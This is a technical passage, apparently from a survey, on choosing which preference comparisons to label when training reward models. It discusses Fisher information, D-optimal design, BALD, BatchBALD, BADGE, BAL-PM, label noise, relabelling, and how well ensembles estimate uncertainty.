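A label that is close to a coin toss can still be informative. Take a reward model whose last layer, the reward head, computes a weighted sum of features. Let w be the weights and d the difference between the two responses' features, so that the model predicts p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·d)). Let y be 1 if the reviewer prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Training on this label pushes the weights in the direction (y − p)d. If the model is right about p, these pushes average out to zero, and their variance is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the labels can determine the weights. Since y − p equals 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p, its average square is

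p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Multiplying this by the outer product of d with itself gives Liu and colleagues' formula for the information in one comparison. The information along the direction in which the responses differ is p(1 − p) times the squared length of d. The table shows this calculation for three pairs.

| Pair | p | Entropy (bits) | Length of d | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
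| A: near-copies | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| B: different, with a likely winner | 0.8 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.16 |
| C: different, but evenly matched | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.25 |

Entropy ranks A above B, yet a label on B provides 64 times as much information. Information adds up over independent labels, and the standard error of the estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred labels on pairs like B give a standard error of 0.25, while reaching the same standard error with pairs like A would take 6,400 labels.

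C is as close a call as A, but labeling it is more informative than labeling either of the others. Its responses might be a thorough answer and a concise one that are about equally good overall. The labels then show how reviewers weigh thoroughness against brevity, which the model needs to learn. Near-ties can therefore be worth labeling, though pairs of nearly identical responses are almost worthless.

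Mistakes can change this ranking. If reviewers give the opposite of their intended answer with probability e, the information at p = 0.5 is multiplied by (1 − 2e)². Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random corresponds to e = 0.05, which leaves 81% of the information. An error rate of 30% leaves only 16%, so C would fall from 0.25 to 0.04. With an error rate of 10%, B would still provide about 0.085 and would overtake C.

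Reviewers also differ in taste, and they often disagree about length, which separates the two responses in C. If one reviewer labels every such pair, the model learns that person's taste as if everyone shared it. Having a different reviewer provide each label avoids this, because the labels then reflect the group's average taste.

### Selecting for information

*Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) turned the formula into a selection method. The method adds up the information matrices of the pairs in a possible batch and looks for the batch whose total has the largest determinant, a rule called D-optimal design. Suppose there are two features and every pair carries 0.25 units of information about one of them. Two pairs about the first feature give a determinant of 0.5 × 0 = 0, while one pair about each feature gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The rule therefore favours informative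 pairs that differ from one another, and it tends to choose pairs with moderate differences in reward.

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompt sets, using responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 500 prompts, and each rule chose between 125 and 1,000 comparisons from 20,000 randomly drawn candidates. They ran every experiment with five random seeds. They measured how well the reward model ranked 500 new responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was. The D-optimal rule and a variant that takes earlier labels into account did better than the other rules, including entropy and BatchBALD, and their results varied less. In a two-dimensional illustration, entropy chose pairs much like those random selection would choose.

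All methods improved when the candidates included responses to different prompts, and entropy improved most. This is likely because two responses with equal scores are often near-copies if they answer the same prompt, but rarely if they answer different ones. However, a person might struggle to compare a recipe with a legal explanation. These experiments did not test whether people could label the selected pairs reliably, because another reward model supplied all the labels.

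Zhao and Jun tested their method on recorded human preferences. Their simpler algorithm estimates the difference in score between two responses and puts a confidence interval around it. The selection score is half the interval's width minus the size of the estimated difference. A positive selection score means the interval still includes zero, so it is unclear which response is better. The three pairs below are invented examples.

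| Pair | Estimated difference | Width on either side | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Clear winner, roughly estimated | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Unresolved | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Uncertainty sampling would choose the near-copies because their estimated difference is smallest. A rule based only on width would choose the clear winner, although its label is already predictable. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses the unresolved pair.

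They prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than selecting by width alone. In their example, each of d pairs depends on its own feature, and every true difference is 1 except one, which is a small ε. Selecting by width needs on the order of d/ε² labels to identify every preferred response, while their rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε at 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

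For the experiment on human preferences, they trained a linear reward head on fixed features from a 2-billion-parameter model, adding 50 labels at a time, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other methods. Plain uncertainty sampling started slowly but eventually came close to their rule's accuracy, while D-optimal selection started well and then stalled. They also used the trained models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Judged by two independent reward models, their rule did better than all five alternatives at three labelling budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. This is direct evidence that selection can beat random choice on real preference labels, but only for a linear head on fixed features.

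An experiment on synthetic data shows how near-copies can hurt uncertainty sampling. The pool held 60 pairs with large feature differences in many directions. The other 40 pairs had differences only 0.15 times as long, which all pointed the same way except for the small component that decided the preference. By the formula above, one of the 60 carries roughly 35 to 40 times as much information as one of the 40. Uncertainty sampling mostly chose from the 40, and even after 20,000 labels it was much worse than random selection at identifying the better responses.

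*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), however, reports that choosing pairs with small predicted gaps produced better policies, especially when more of the budget went to the early rounds. The study's setup favoured close calls, because a simulated reviewer supplied the labels and the cost calculation treated every pair as equally hard to judge.

### Wrong labels in a selected set

In the threshold problem, a binary search needed about ten labels because reviewers never made mistakes. If they err 10% of the time, all ten answers are correct in only 35% of searches. A single error discards the half that contains the threshold, and every later item comes from the wrong half. In a large random sample, a wrong label has many correct ones around it, so a model can treat it as an exception.

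Selecting by uncertainty may therefore collect more wrong labels, because items that are hard for the model are hard for people too, and each wrong label may do more damage because it lies near the boundary. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* separates these two effects, using logistic regression on three two-class datasets with 100 random seeds. Each run started with 20 correct labels and added more until it had 120. Up to 30% of the labels in the rest of the pool were wrong, with the errors falling either at random or more often on difficult items.

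With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random selection by 1.1 to 1.8 points of average accuracy. On the breast-cancer diagnosis dataset, errors on difficult items reduced that lead by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than random errors did at six of the eight error rates. The other two datasets showed no such effect. Among training sets with about the same number of wrong labels, errors on difficult items were not reliably more harmful than random errors, and on one dataset they were less harmful. The harm in this experiment therefore came mainly from collecting more wrong labels. Even with 30% errors, uncertainty sampling's average accuracy over the whole labelling process never fell below that of random selection.

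That result is fairly reassuring, but no item had more than a 45% chance of a wrong label, and the clean starting set helped the model find roughly the right boundary. Even with no label errors, uncertainty sampling on one dataset raised accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks items, by 2.2 points. Reward models are used to rank responses, so a gain in accuracy alone may not make them more useful.

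Other simulations found that label errors can remove the advantage. Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, report that margin-based selection with a neural network beat random selection when the labels were correct but fell behind when a moderate share were wrong. Unlike the previous study, theirs also included errors in the starting set. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2024), in *Improve Cost Efficiency of Active Learning over Noisy Dataset*, found that uncertainty sampling also did worse than random selection on average when the two classes overlapped heavily, and about as well when they overlapped little. Their runs stopped after 20 rounds of two labels each, so a cold start may have contributed.

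Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, simulated reviewers whose errors depended directly on the model's uncertainty. Entropy selection scored 0.008 to 0.040 lower in F1 than random selection on four of five datasets and 0.008 higher on the fifth. The simulation was harsh because its reviewers erred more consistently than real ones usually do. They all correctly labelled the items the model was confident about, but any reviewer less than about 71% accurate always mislabelled the two-class items the model was most uncertain about.

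Their remedy sends the most uncertain items to the most accurate reviewers and skips items whose expected error is too high. On a spam-detection dataset, it reached an F1 of 0.949, compared with 0.879 for entropy selection and 0.904 for random selection. Better assignment alone raised entropy selection only to 0.889, so skipping the unreliable items accounted for most of the gain. But the cut-off for skipping matched the level at which the simulation made labels wrong, so the method should have received almost no wrong labels. A real team would have to estimate the cut-off.

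### When to label an item again

More labels do not always make up for poor ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to its seed set brought almost no improvement, while a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. Curation changes more than the error rate, so this comparison does not isolate the value of correct labels, but it suggests that spending part of the budget on checking labels can be worthwhile.

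Checking labels seems to help more when the items were selected by uncertainty than when they were selected at random. When Forhad and Shi spent 20% of the budget on relabelling randomly chosen items, results improved visibly for margin-based selection but hardly at all for random selection. In a later test on handwritten digits, simulated reviewers confused similar digits, such as 1 and 7. Margin-based selection reached 70.1% accuracy when the whole budget went to new items, 74.2% when part went to relabelling items at random, and 84.9% when that part went to relabelling items whose labels looked suspicious.

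The rule for spotting suspicious labels mattered less. A rival method from *ActiveLab* (2023) reached 83.7% in the same test and had been ahead earlier. In *ActiveLab*'s own experiments, allowing examples to be labelled a second time worked as well as or better than labelling only new ones, and the difference was larger when reviewers made more mistakes. Forhad and Shi likewise found little difference between relabelling methods when only 10% of labels were wrong.

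A second label has a practical advantage over a first one, because the existing label can be compared with the model's prediction. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) points out that an unlabelled item cannot be mislabelled. When a confident prediction contradicts an item's label, that suggests one of them is wrong, and another opinion can help settle which.

Labeling a new item is often more useful than relabeling an old one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a second independent label on a pair provides as much information as a first label on another pair with identical features, and a pair that differs in a direction few labels have covered provides more than either. In *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025) argue against returning an item to its reviewer, since the pool usually contains similar items and the same person may repeat the mistake. Their method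 sets suspicious labels aside and picks new items from the same region, which improved several coverage-based selection methods on image data.

Relabelling therefore makes most sense when a suspicious label strongly influences the model, the pool has no good substitute, and a different reviewer is available. It can also be expensive. If reviewers err independently 20% of the time, a majority vote of three reduces the error rate to 10.4% but triples the cost of reviewing.

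When reviewers compare two responses, they may disagree because their tastes differ, and a majority vote hides that disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every reviewer's verdict instead of the majority vote, and had the models predict a range of rewards for each response. These models were better than standard ones at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could use such a model to find pairs on which another vote would probably only confirm that reviewers are divided.

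## Near-duplicates when the most uncertain items are labelled together

Even when a reward model can learn from every comparison and reviewers label them all reliably, much of the labelling budget may go to comparisons that give the model the same information. Selection scores measure the model's uncertainty before any of the new labels arrive. Labelling one comparison may remove most of the uncertainty about another, but reviewers already have both in the same batch. If this happens often, the fourth premise, that the model learns different things from the top-scoring comparisons, is false.

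Retraining after every label would avoid the problem, but reviewers would spend most of their time waiting. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, selected 320 comparisons per round for 75 rounds. Choosing them one at a time would have meant retraining about 24,000 times. Batches also let many reviewers work in parallel.

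### Ten copies of one question

Suppose a developer wants to know whether reviewers prefer replies that open with an apology. Half the members of a committee predict they do, and half predict the opposite. Individual labels match the general preference 90% of the time. For two replies that differ only in the apology, half the members therefore give a probability of 0.9 that the reply with the apology is preferred, and half give 0.1. BALD scores the pair at 0.53 bits.

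The pool contains ten apology pairs and ten pairs about ten unrelated questions, each of which scores 0.2 bits. A developer who takes the ten highest scores gets all ten apology pairs, whose scores total 5.3 bits. But the apology question has only two equally likely answers, so labelling all ten pairs can provide at most 1 bit of information about it. The scores of the ten unrelated pairs total only 2 bits, but labelling them provides the full 2 bits because each pair is about a different question.

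The table shows how quickly the apology pairs lose their value, assuming that reviewers' errors are independent.

| Apology pairs labelled | Sum of BALD scores (bits) | Information gained (bits) | Added by the last pair (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 5.31 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

A second apology pair is still worth labelling, because the label on the first might be one of the 10% that go against the general preference. A third adds less information than an unrelated pair would, so the best batch of ten has two apology pairs and eight unrelated ones. Labelling that batch gives 2.34 bits of information.

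Labelling some items can change the uncertainty scores of similar ones. In *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on handwritten digits, adding one label at a time, and tracked every image's BALD score. After about 50 labels, the ranking of the images that started in the top 1% had begun to reverse, because the model had by then learned from similar images.

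### Scoring the batch as a whole

*BatchBALD* replaces the sum of separate scores with the information that all the labels in a batch provide together:

BatchBALD = (entropy of the batch's labels, taken together) − (average of the same entropy for each committee member)

For any one member, the labels are independent, so the second term is the sum of the single-item entropies. For the ten apology pairs it is 4.69 bits, all of it due to individual reviewers departing from the general preference. Adding up BALD scores treats the ten labels as unrelated coin tosses, which makes the first term 10 bits and the total score 5.31 bits. But because the labels will mostly agree with one another, their joint entropy is only 5.69 bits, and the correct score is 1 bit.

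Trying every possible batch to find the best one is impossible, since a pool of 10,000 items contains more than 10³³ different batches of ten. BatchBALD instead builds the batch greedily. It starts with the highest-scoring item, then repeatedly adds the item that most increases the joint score until the batch is full. In the apology example, this produces the best batch.

The joint score is submodular, meaning that an item never adds more to a batch than it would have added to a smaller part of that batch. By a standard theorem, the greedy method is therefore guaranteed to find a batch with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible joint score. The guarantee covers only the score, which is calculated from the committee's own predictions. If those predictions are a poor guide to what the model has yet to learn, a batch with a nearly perfect score may still be a bad one.

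The joint entropy takes a lot of computation because it depends on every combination of labels the batch could receive. Ten comparisons with two possible verdicts each have 1,024 combinations, which is manageable, but ten images with 47 possible classes each have about 5 × 10¹⁶. The implementation in *BatchBALD* calculates the entropy exactly for roughly the first four items and then estimates it from 10,000 sampled combinations, which adds noise.

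A small committee also limits how large a batch BatchBALD can usefully choose. BatchBALD scores a batch by how much its labels would reveal about which committee member is right, which for ten members is at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Once a batch is large enough to come close to that limit, further items add almost nothing to the score, and the choice among them becomes arbitrary. This may be one reason why BatchBALD did worse than D-optimal design in the tests by Shen and colleagues, whose batches held at least 125 comparisons.

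### When BALD fell below random selection

The clearest demonstration of the problem is an experiment in *BatchBALD* on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The training set included two extra copies of every image, all slightly altered by random noise, and each method selected ten images per round. BALD did worse than random selection and two other uncertainty scores only matched it, while the BatchBALD method did well.

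The harm grew with the number of copies. BALD needed 120 labels to reach 90% accuracy on the original images, 160 with one extra copy of each, 280 with two and 300 with four. BatchBALD needed about 100 in every case. These are medians of only six runs, but the trend is too strong to be explained by chance in a few of them.

A dataset built out of duplicates favours a method designed to avoid them. EMNIST, which has 47 classes of letters and digits, is a fairer test because it has no added copies. With batches of only five, BALD still failed to beat random selection on EMNIST, and BatchBALD beat both. BALD had picked very few examples of some classes. Starting without any labels probably hurt BALD too, but BatchBALD did well from the same start.

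On the original MNIST images, BALD got substantially worse as the batch size rose from 1 to 40. BatchBALD with batches of ten did nearly as well as choosing images one at a time. It needed 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, while BALD needed 250 at the same batch size. This reduction of a fifth is useful but much smaller than the reduction with added copies, so how much joint scoring helps depends heavily on how repetitive the pool is. Kirsch and colleagues point out that repeated data are very common in industry, but that the creators of standard benchmarks usually remove them.

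### BADGE and other methods based on direction

*Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces BADGE, a method that avoids joint probabilities. BADGE temporarily assumes that the model's most likely label for an item is correct, then calculates a gradient, a vector that describes how training on that label would change the last layer's weights. The gradient is long when the model is uncertain, and its direction depends on the item's features.

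BADGE then picks items one at a time at random, with probabilities proportional to the squared distance between an item's gradient and the nearest gradient already chosen. A near-copy of a chosen item has almost the same gradient, so it is very unlikely to be picked. For a reward head that computes a weighted sum of features, the gradient's length is the probability of the less likely verdict times the length of the feature difference between the two responses. A pair of nearly identical responses therefore has a short gradient even when the verdict is uncertain, so BADGE should also avoid such pairs, which uncertainty sampling tends to choose.

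BADGE generally matched or beat the best alternative in tests on seven datasets, with three kinds of network and batches of 100 to 10,000. Ash and colleagues trained these networks without data augmentation, but the later comparison by Lüth and colleagues, which used tuned networks, also favoured BADGE.

BADGE is also much faster than BatchBALD. Kirsch and colleagues timed how long each method took to select items from a pool of 10,000 with ten classes, excluding training.

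| Items selected | Highest BALD scores | BADGE | BatchBALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 seconds | 9 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 100 | 0.2 seconds | 82 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| 500 | 0.2 seconds | 7 minutes | 8.3 hours |

Their own remedy, adding random noise to the scores, took no longer than picking the highest ones.

D-optimal design, which Shen and colleagues applied to reward models, belongs to the same family. They note that if the uncertainty about the weights is Gaussian, its entropy depends only on a determinant, so minimizing that entropy gives the D-optimal rule without enumerating labels. *ActiveDPO* (2025) extends the idea to policies trained directly on comparisons. It scores a pair by the difference between the gradients of the two responses' rewards, and gives less weight to directions that earlier selections have covered. Such methods treat a deep network as roughly linear around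 its current weights, and Liu and colleagues caution that the quality of these approximations has not been fully studied.

### Repeated prompts in preference data

Melo and colleagues looked for the same problem in real human preferences. Their pool held 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, labelled for an earlier project. The comparisons covered only about 14,000 different posts, so each post appeared in six or seven on average. A pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters turned every post and summary into features, and an ensemble of small networks learned preferences from them. Each experiment started with 320 labels and ran with five random seeds.

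BALD did no better than random selection on new Reddit comparisons. In a typical BALD batch of 320 comparisons, only about 70% of the posts were distinct. In the first batch, one post about a couple who had been together for a year appeared more than ten times. Those comparisons could involve different summaries, but a label on one probably gave a good deal of information about the others. A random batch of 320 from the same pool would contain hardly any repeated posts.

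Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus to the BALD score for prompts unlike those already selected. The bonus is an estimate of how much the prompt would increase the entropy of the selected set, meaning how widely its prompts are spread across the feature space. With the settings they used, and leaving out a constant, the score is

score = BALD + 0.01 × [log D − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)]

Here D is the distance from the prompt to its 13th-nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, and n is the number of selected prompts within that distance. A prompt in a sparse region has a larger D and so gets a larger bonus. The first selected neighbour lowers the score by 0.01, the second by another 0.005, and so on. Each time BAL-PM adds a comparison to the batch, it updates n for nearby prompts. The BALD scores stay fixed until the next round, so the ensemble needs no retraining within a batch.

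Melo and colleagues report that BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on new Reddit comparisons and 68% fewer on comparisons between summaries of news articles. None of the training labels came from news, so the second figure means that BAL-PM needed 68% fewer Reddit labels to predict preferences about news equally well. The news test had only 2,284 comparisons. BALD also beat random selection on that test, so BAL-PM's saving relative to BALD must be smaller than 68%.

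With 24,000 labels, BAL-PM also matched a model trained on the full set of 92,858, a reduction of 74%. The full set is a much easier baseline to beat than random selection. If the 33% saving over random selection still held at that point, random selection would have needed only about 36,000 labels to match the full-set model.

Further tests suggest that the repeats were a large part of BALD's problem. Adding BAL-PM's variety bonus to two other uncertainty scores improved both. Using the bonus without BALD worked less well than the full method, so variety alone was not enough. Even with language models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters, BALD had no advantage over random selection on the Reddit data, while BAL-PM saved 31% to 33% of the labels.

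Replacing BALD with total uncertainty made BAL-PM much worse, the opposite of what *probly* found on tabular data. Melo and colleagues attribute the decline to heavy label noise in preference datasets, where reviewers typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

The savings would be harder to achieve in practice. Melo and colleagues used 33,083 labelled comparisons, more than the 24,000 they trained on, to decide when to stop training and to choose the settings of the bonus. They used the same data to decide when to stop training the random baseline, and making the weight of 0.01 ten times larger or smaller did little harm, so the comparison is probably sound. But a developer would have to use settings from someone else's data or pay for extra labels. Melo and colleagues also measured only how well the models predicted preferences, and did not train a language model with the resulting rewards.

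BAL-PM also depends on the quality of the features. Melo and colleagues warn that nonsensical prompts could receive large bonuses if they are scattered across the feature space, and reviewers would spend their time on those prompts.

### When repeats do little harm

BALD and BatchBALD are identical when the batch contains one item, and they differ little when it contains a few and the pool is varied. Small batches are practical if retraining is quick. Shen and colleagues trained a small network on fixed features, which took a few minutes with 10,000 labels. Their D-optimal rules did better with smaller batches, but the other methods showed no clear trend. At the pace of the Skywork annotators, batches of 50 would mean retraining 40 to 60 times a week. That is easy with a small network but takes a lot of compute with a reward model in which training adjusts every weight.

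Batches can also grow as the model improves. In a run on handwritten digits, Kirsch and colleagues stopped updating the BALD scores partway through and kept selecting from the old ranking. When they stopped at 20 labels, accuracy began to suffer after about 20 more labels. When they waited until 120 labels, the next 50 selections were as good as those made with fresh scores. This was a single run on an easy task, so the numbers may not carry over to preference data. Still, it makes sense that later batches can be larger, because one more label changes a well-trained model less.

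The simplest precaution is to allow only one comparison per prompt in each batch. This takes no extra effort and would have removed the repeated posts from BALD's batches, but Melo and colleagues did not test it as a baseline, so nobody knows how much of BAL-PM's advantage it would have matched. If a pool has only one comparison per prompt, BAL-PM probably has less to correct.

Labels on different prompts can still teach the model the same thing. Ten users may ask the same question in different words, and the ten apology pairs could come from ten unrelated conversations. BAL-PM's bonus would not detect the repetition in those pairs because it depends only on the prompts. A method that compares the differences between responses, such as D-optimal design, could detect it if the model's features represent the apology in much the same way each time.

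## Whether reward-model ensembles know what they do not know

BALD, BatchBALD and BAL-PM all start from the disagreement within an ensemble and assume that its members disagree most where the model lacks data. This is the fifth premise, that the selection score measures ignorance. Researchers can test it fairly directly by building a task with known true probabilities and comparing the ensemble's disagreement with its errors.

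### Four selection rules and no clear gain

Gleave and Irving tested ensemble-based selection on a language model with 417 million parameters. Each ensemble member was a copy of the pretrained model with its own randomly initialized last layer, and they fine-tuned the whole copy on human comparisons between summaries. For each member, they randomly gave every comparison a weight of 0 or 2, so each member learned from a different half of the data.

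The pool was the same set of 92,858 Reddit comparisons that Melo and colleagues later used. Each label went to one of 16 randomly drawn candidates, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving compared four ways of choosing among the 16:

- random selection
- uncertainty sampling
- variance, which takes the comparison on which the members' probabilities vary most
- Thompson sampling, which picks one member at random and takes the candidate to which that member gives the highest reward.

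Over five random seeds, none of the other three rules significantly beat random selection. The result was the same with 1,024 labels, and on comparisons between summaries of news articles.

Five seeds are too few to rule out a modest gain. When Gleave and Irving trained the same model on the full dataset, it agreed with reviewers on 61.8% of new comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points between seeds. If the selection runs varied as much, the experiment could reliably detect only a gain of at least about five points. A gain that large was unlikely, since even training on the full dataset raised agreement less than 12 points above chance.

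Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because label noise varied so much between comparisons that it masked the uncertainty due to lack of data. An ensemble should be able to separate these two kinds of uncertainty, so the variance rule's failure needed another explanation. They considered three: the ensemble's estimates could be poor, the rule that turned them into a ranking could be at fault, or the comparisons could all be about equally informative, in which case no rule would help much.

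### Comparing disagreement with known errors

To test the uncertainty estimates, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it as an oracle, treating its predictions as the truth. They drew artificial labels from the oracle's probabilities and trained ensembles on some of them. For each comparison, they could then calculate the ensemble's error, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its prediction and the oracle's, and the variance of its members' predictions. The Spearman correlation between error and variance would be 1 if ranking the comparisons by either measure gave the same order, and 0 if the two rankings were unrelated.

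The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest in any of the tests. Even at 0.36, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error. Larger models did slightly better, and the random weighting of the data made no significant difference.

The same reward models gave well-calibrated probabilities when trained on the human labels. When a model gave one summary a 70% chance of being preferred, reviewers preferred it about 70% of the time, so checking calibration alone would not have revealed any problem.

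Gleave and Irving conclude that poor uncertainty estimates largely explain the failed selection experiment, but the correlation of 0.36 between estimated uncertainty and actual error is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Even an estimator that gave the exact typical size of the error on each comparison could not rank the actual errors perfectly, because chance makes some of them larger or smaller than usual. If errors follow a bell curve and their typical size is within a factor of 1.6 of the median on about two-thirds of comparisons, the best possible estimator would reach a correlation of only about 0.4. The observed correlation could therefore come from a bad ensemble, or from a decent ensemble and a pool in which the model has a similar amount left to learn about most comparisons. Selection would be difficult in either case, but only a bad ensemble would be a reason to look for a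 better estimator.

They also suggest, by extrapolation, that thousands of members might be enough, which seems optimistic. For normally distributed predictions, a variance calculated from K members has a relative standard error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is 100% for three members and 22% for 42. Thousands of members would remove most of that 22%, but would not reduce errors that all the members share.

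### Members that share a pretrained model

Gleave and Irving's explanation is that the members were too similar, because all of them began as copies of one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to its pretrained state, but if this explanation is right, staying close also keeps the members alike. Gleave and Irving did not train an ensemble from several pretrained models, so they did not test it.

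Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) made much of the missing comparison in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The versions differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

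The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on familiar data. For the largest size on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when picking the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. At every size, models scored each other's top choices higher when they shared the same pretraining.

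Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and used their average score to choose among generated summaries. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the unassisted policy. Summaries chosen by single reward models of the largest size won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90% for ensembles with different pretraining. Sharing a pretrained model therefore gave less than half the improvement that different pretraining did. An evaluation with a separate language model confirmed the advantage of different pretraining on summaries but found no significant difference on dialogue.

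Reward models that share a pretrained model resemble one another, as Gleave and Irving suspected. But Eisenstein and colleagues did not use their ensembles to select comparisons for labelling, and more disagreement within an ensemble helps selection only if it occurs on the comparisons worth labelling.

Some large errors remained even when the ensemble's members had different pretraining. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue policy against the ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long. All the members rewarded these changes, so a rule that selects responses for review when members disagree would probably have missed the responses that most needed it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary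 between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### How newer estimators produce disagreement

Pretraining several large language models just to measure uncertainty usually takes too much compute, so newer methods start from one pretrained model and create variation in ways that require less.

The simplest ensemble uses many heads on top of one language model. The language model, with its weights frozen, turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each head is a small neural network with its own random starting weights that turns the embedding into a reward. The average of the heads' outputs is the predicted reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. The large model runs only once per response, so 20 heads add very little computation.

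The heads may drift towards the same answer everywhere if nothing keeps them apart. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, discourage this by penalizing the distance between the trained weights and their random starting values. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) gives each head a similar penalty. Labels can still pull the heads into agreement on responses like those in the training data, but on other responses nothing outweighs the penalty, so the heads keep their initial differences. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, also use an ensemble of heads but continue to train the language model underneath, and report needing far fewer labels with simulated feedback.

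In the Bradley-Terry model, only differences between scores matter, so the standard deviation of raw scores can be high even when the heads agree completely about a preference. One head might score two responses 3 and 1, while another scores them −5 and −7. Both give the first response a 0.88 probability of being preferred, but their scores for it are eight points apart. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Gleave and Irving avoided it by measuring the variance of the probabilities.

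Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, replace the separate heads with one small network, the epinet. It receives the embedding together with a random vector z, and the full prediction is

prediction = base output + trained part (embedding, z) + fixed random part (embedding, z)

The fixed part is a network with random weights that training never changes. Suppose it adds 2 to a reward difference for one value of z and subtracts 2 for another. On labeled comparisons, the trained part learns to cancel these amounts, so the prediction hardly depends on z. On an unfamiliar comparison, the trained part may output nearly zero. If the base output is also zero, the two values of z give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The spread between them is the uncertainty estimate. A developer can draw as many values of z as needed after running the large model once.

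Osband and colleagues found that an epinet was better at jointly predicting several ImageNet labels than an ensemble of 100 networks, while using fewer parameters than two of those networks. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports that this advantage also held on data unlike the training set. This is some evidence against Eisenstein and colleagues' suspicion that epinets would fail far from the training data in the same way as ensembles, though neither test involved a reward model.

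Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets the ensemble members differ inside the language model. It freezes each large weight matrix and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) gives each member its own corrections, so the members can learn different embeddings, which heads on a frozen model cannot do. The language model must therefore run separately for each member.

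Dropout creates ensemble members by switching off random parts of one network. In the version for DPO, a developer trains the policy with dropout on its final embedding, then scores each response under, say, 20 random masks and takes the standard deviation of the implied rewards. This requires training only one model, but Osband and colleagues note that several papers have found that dropout very poorly approximates the uncertainty it is supposed to represent.

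The last common method has no members at all. A Bayesian linear head computes the reward as a weighted sum of the embedding's features and keeps track of how precisely the labels have determined the weights. If d is the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in a labelled pair, and x is the embedding of a new response, then

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

uncertainty = √(xᵀ H⁻¹ x)

The sum runs over all labelled pairs, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how uncertain the weights are before any labelling. Some implementations omit the factor p(1 − p) because it changes whenever the model does. With λ = 1 and that factor omitted, 24 labelled pairs that differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second give H diagonal entries of 25 and 1. A response with one unit of only the first feature then has an uncertainty of 0.2, compared with 1 for a response with one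 unit of only the second.

This measures missing data almost directly, at least within the embedding. But without the factor p(1 − p), the formula does not use the labels, so the uncertainty would be the same if every label were reversed or if no weighted sum could fit them. Also, if the frozen model gives a correct program and a subtly broken one almost the same features, labeling one reduces the uncertainty about both. Heads and epinets on frozen features share this weakness.

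### No estimator wins throughout

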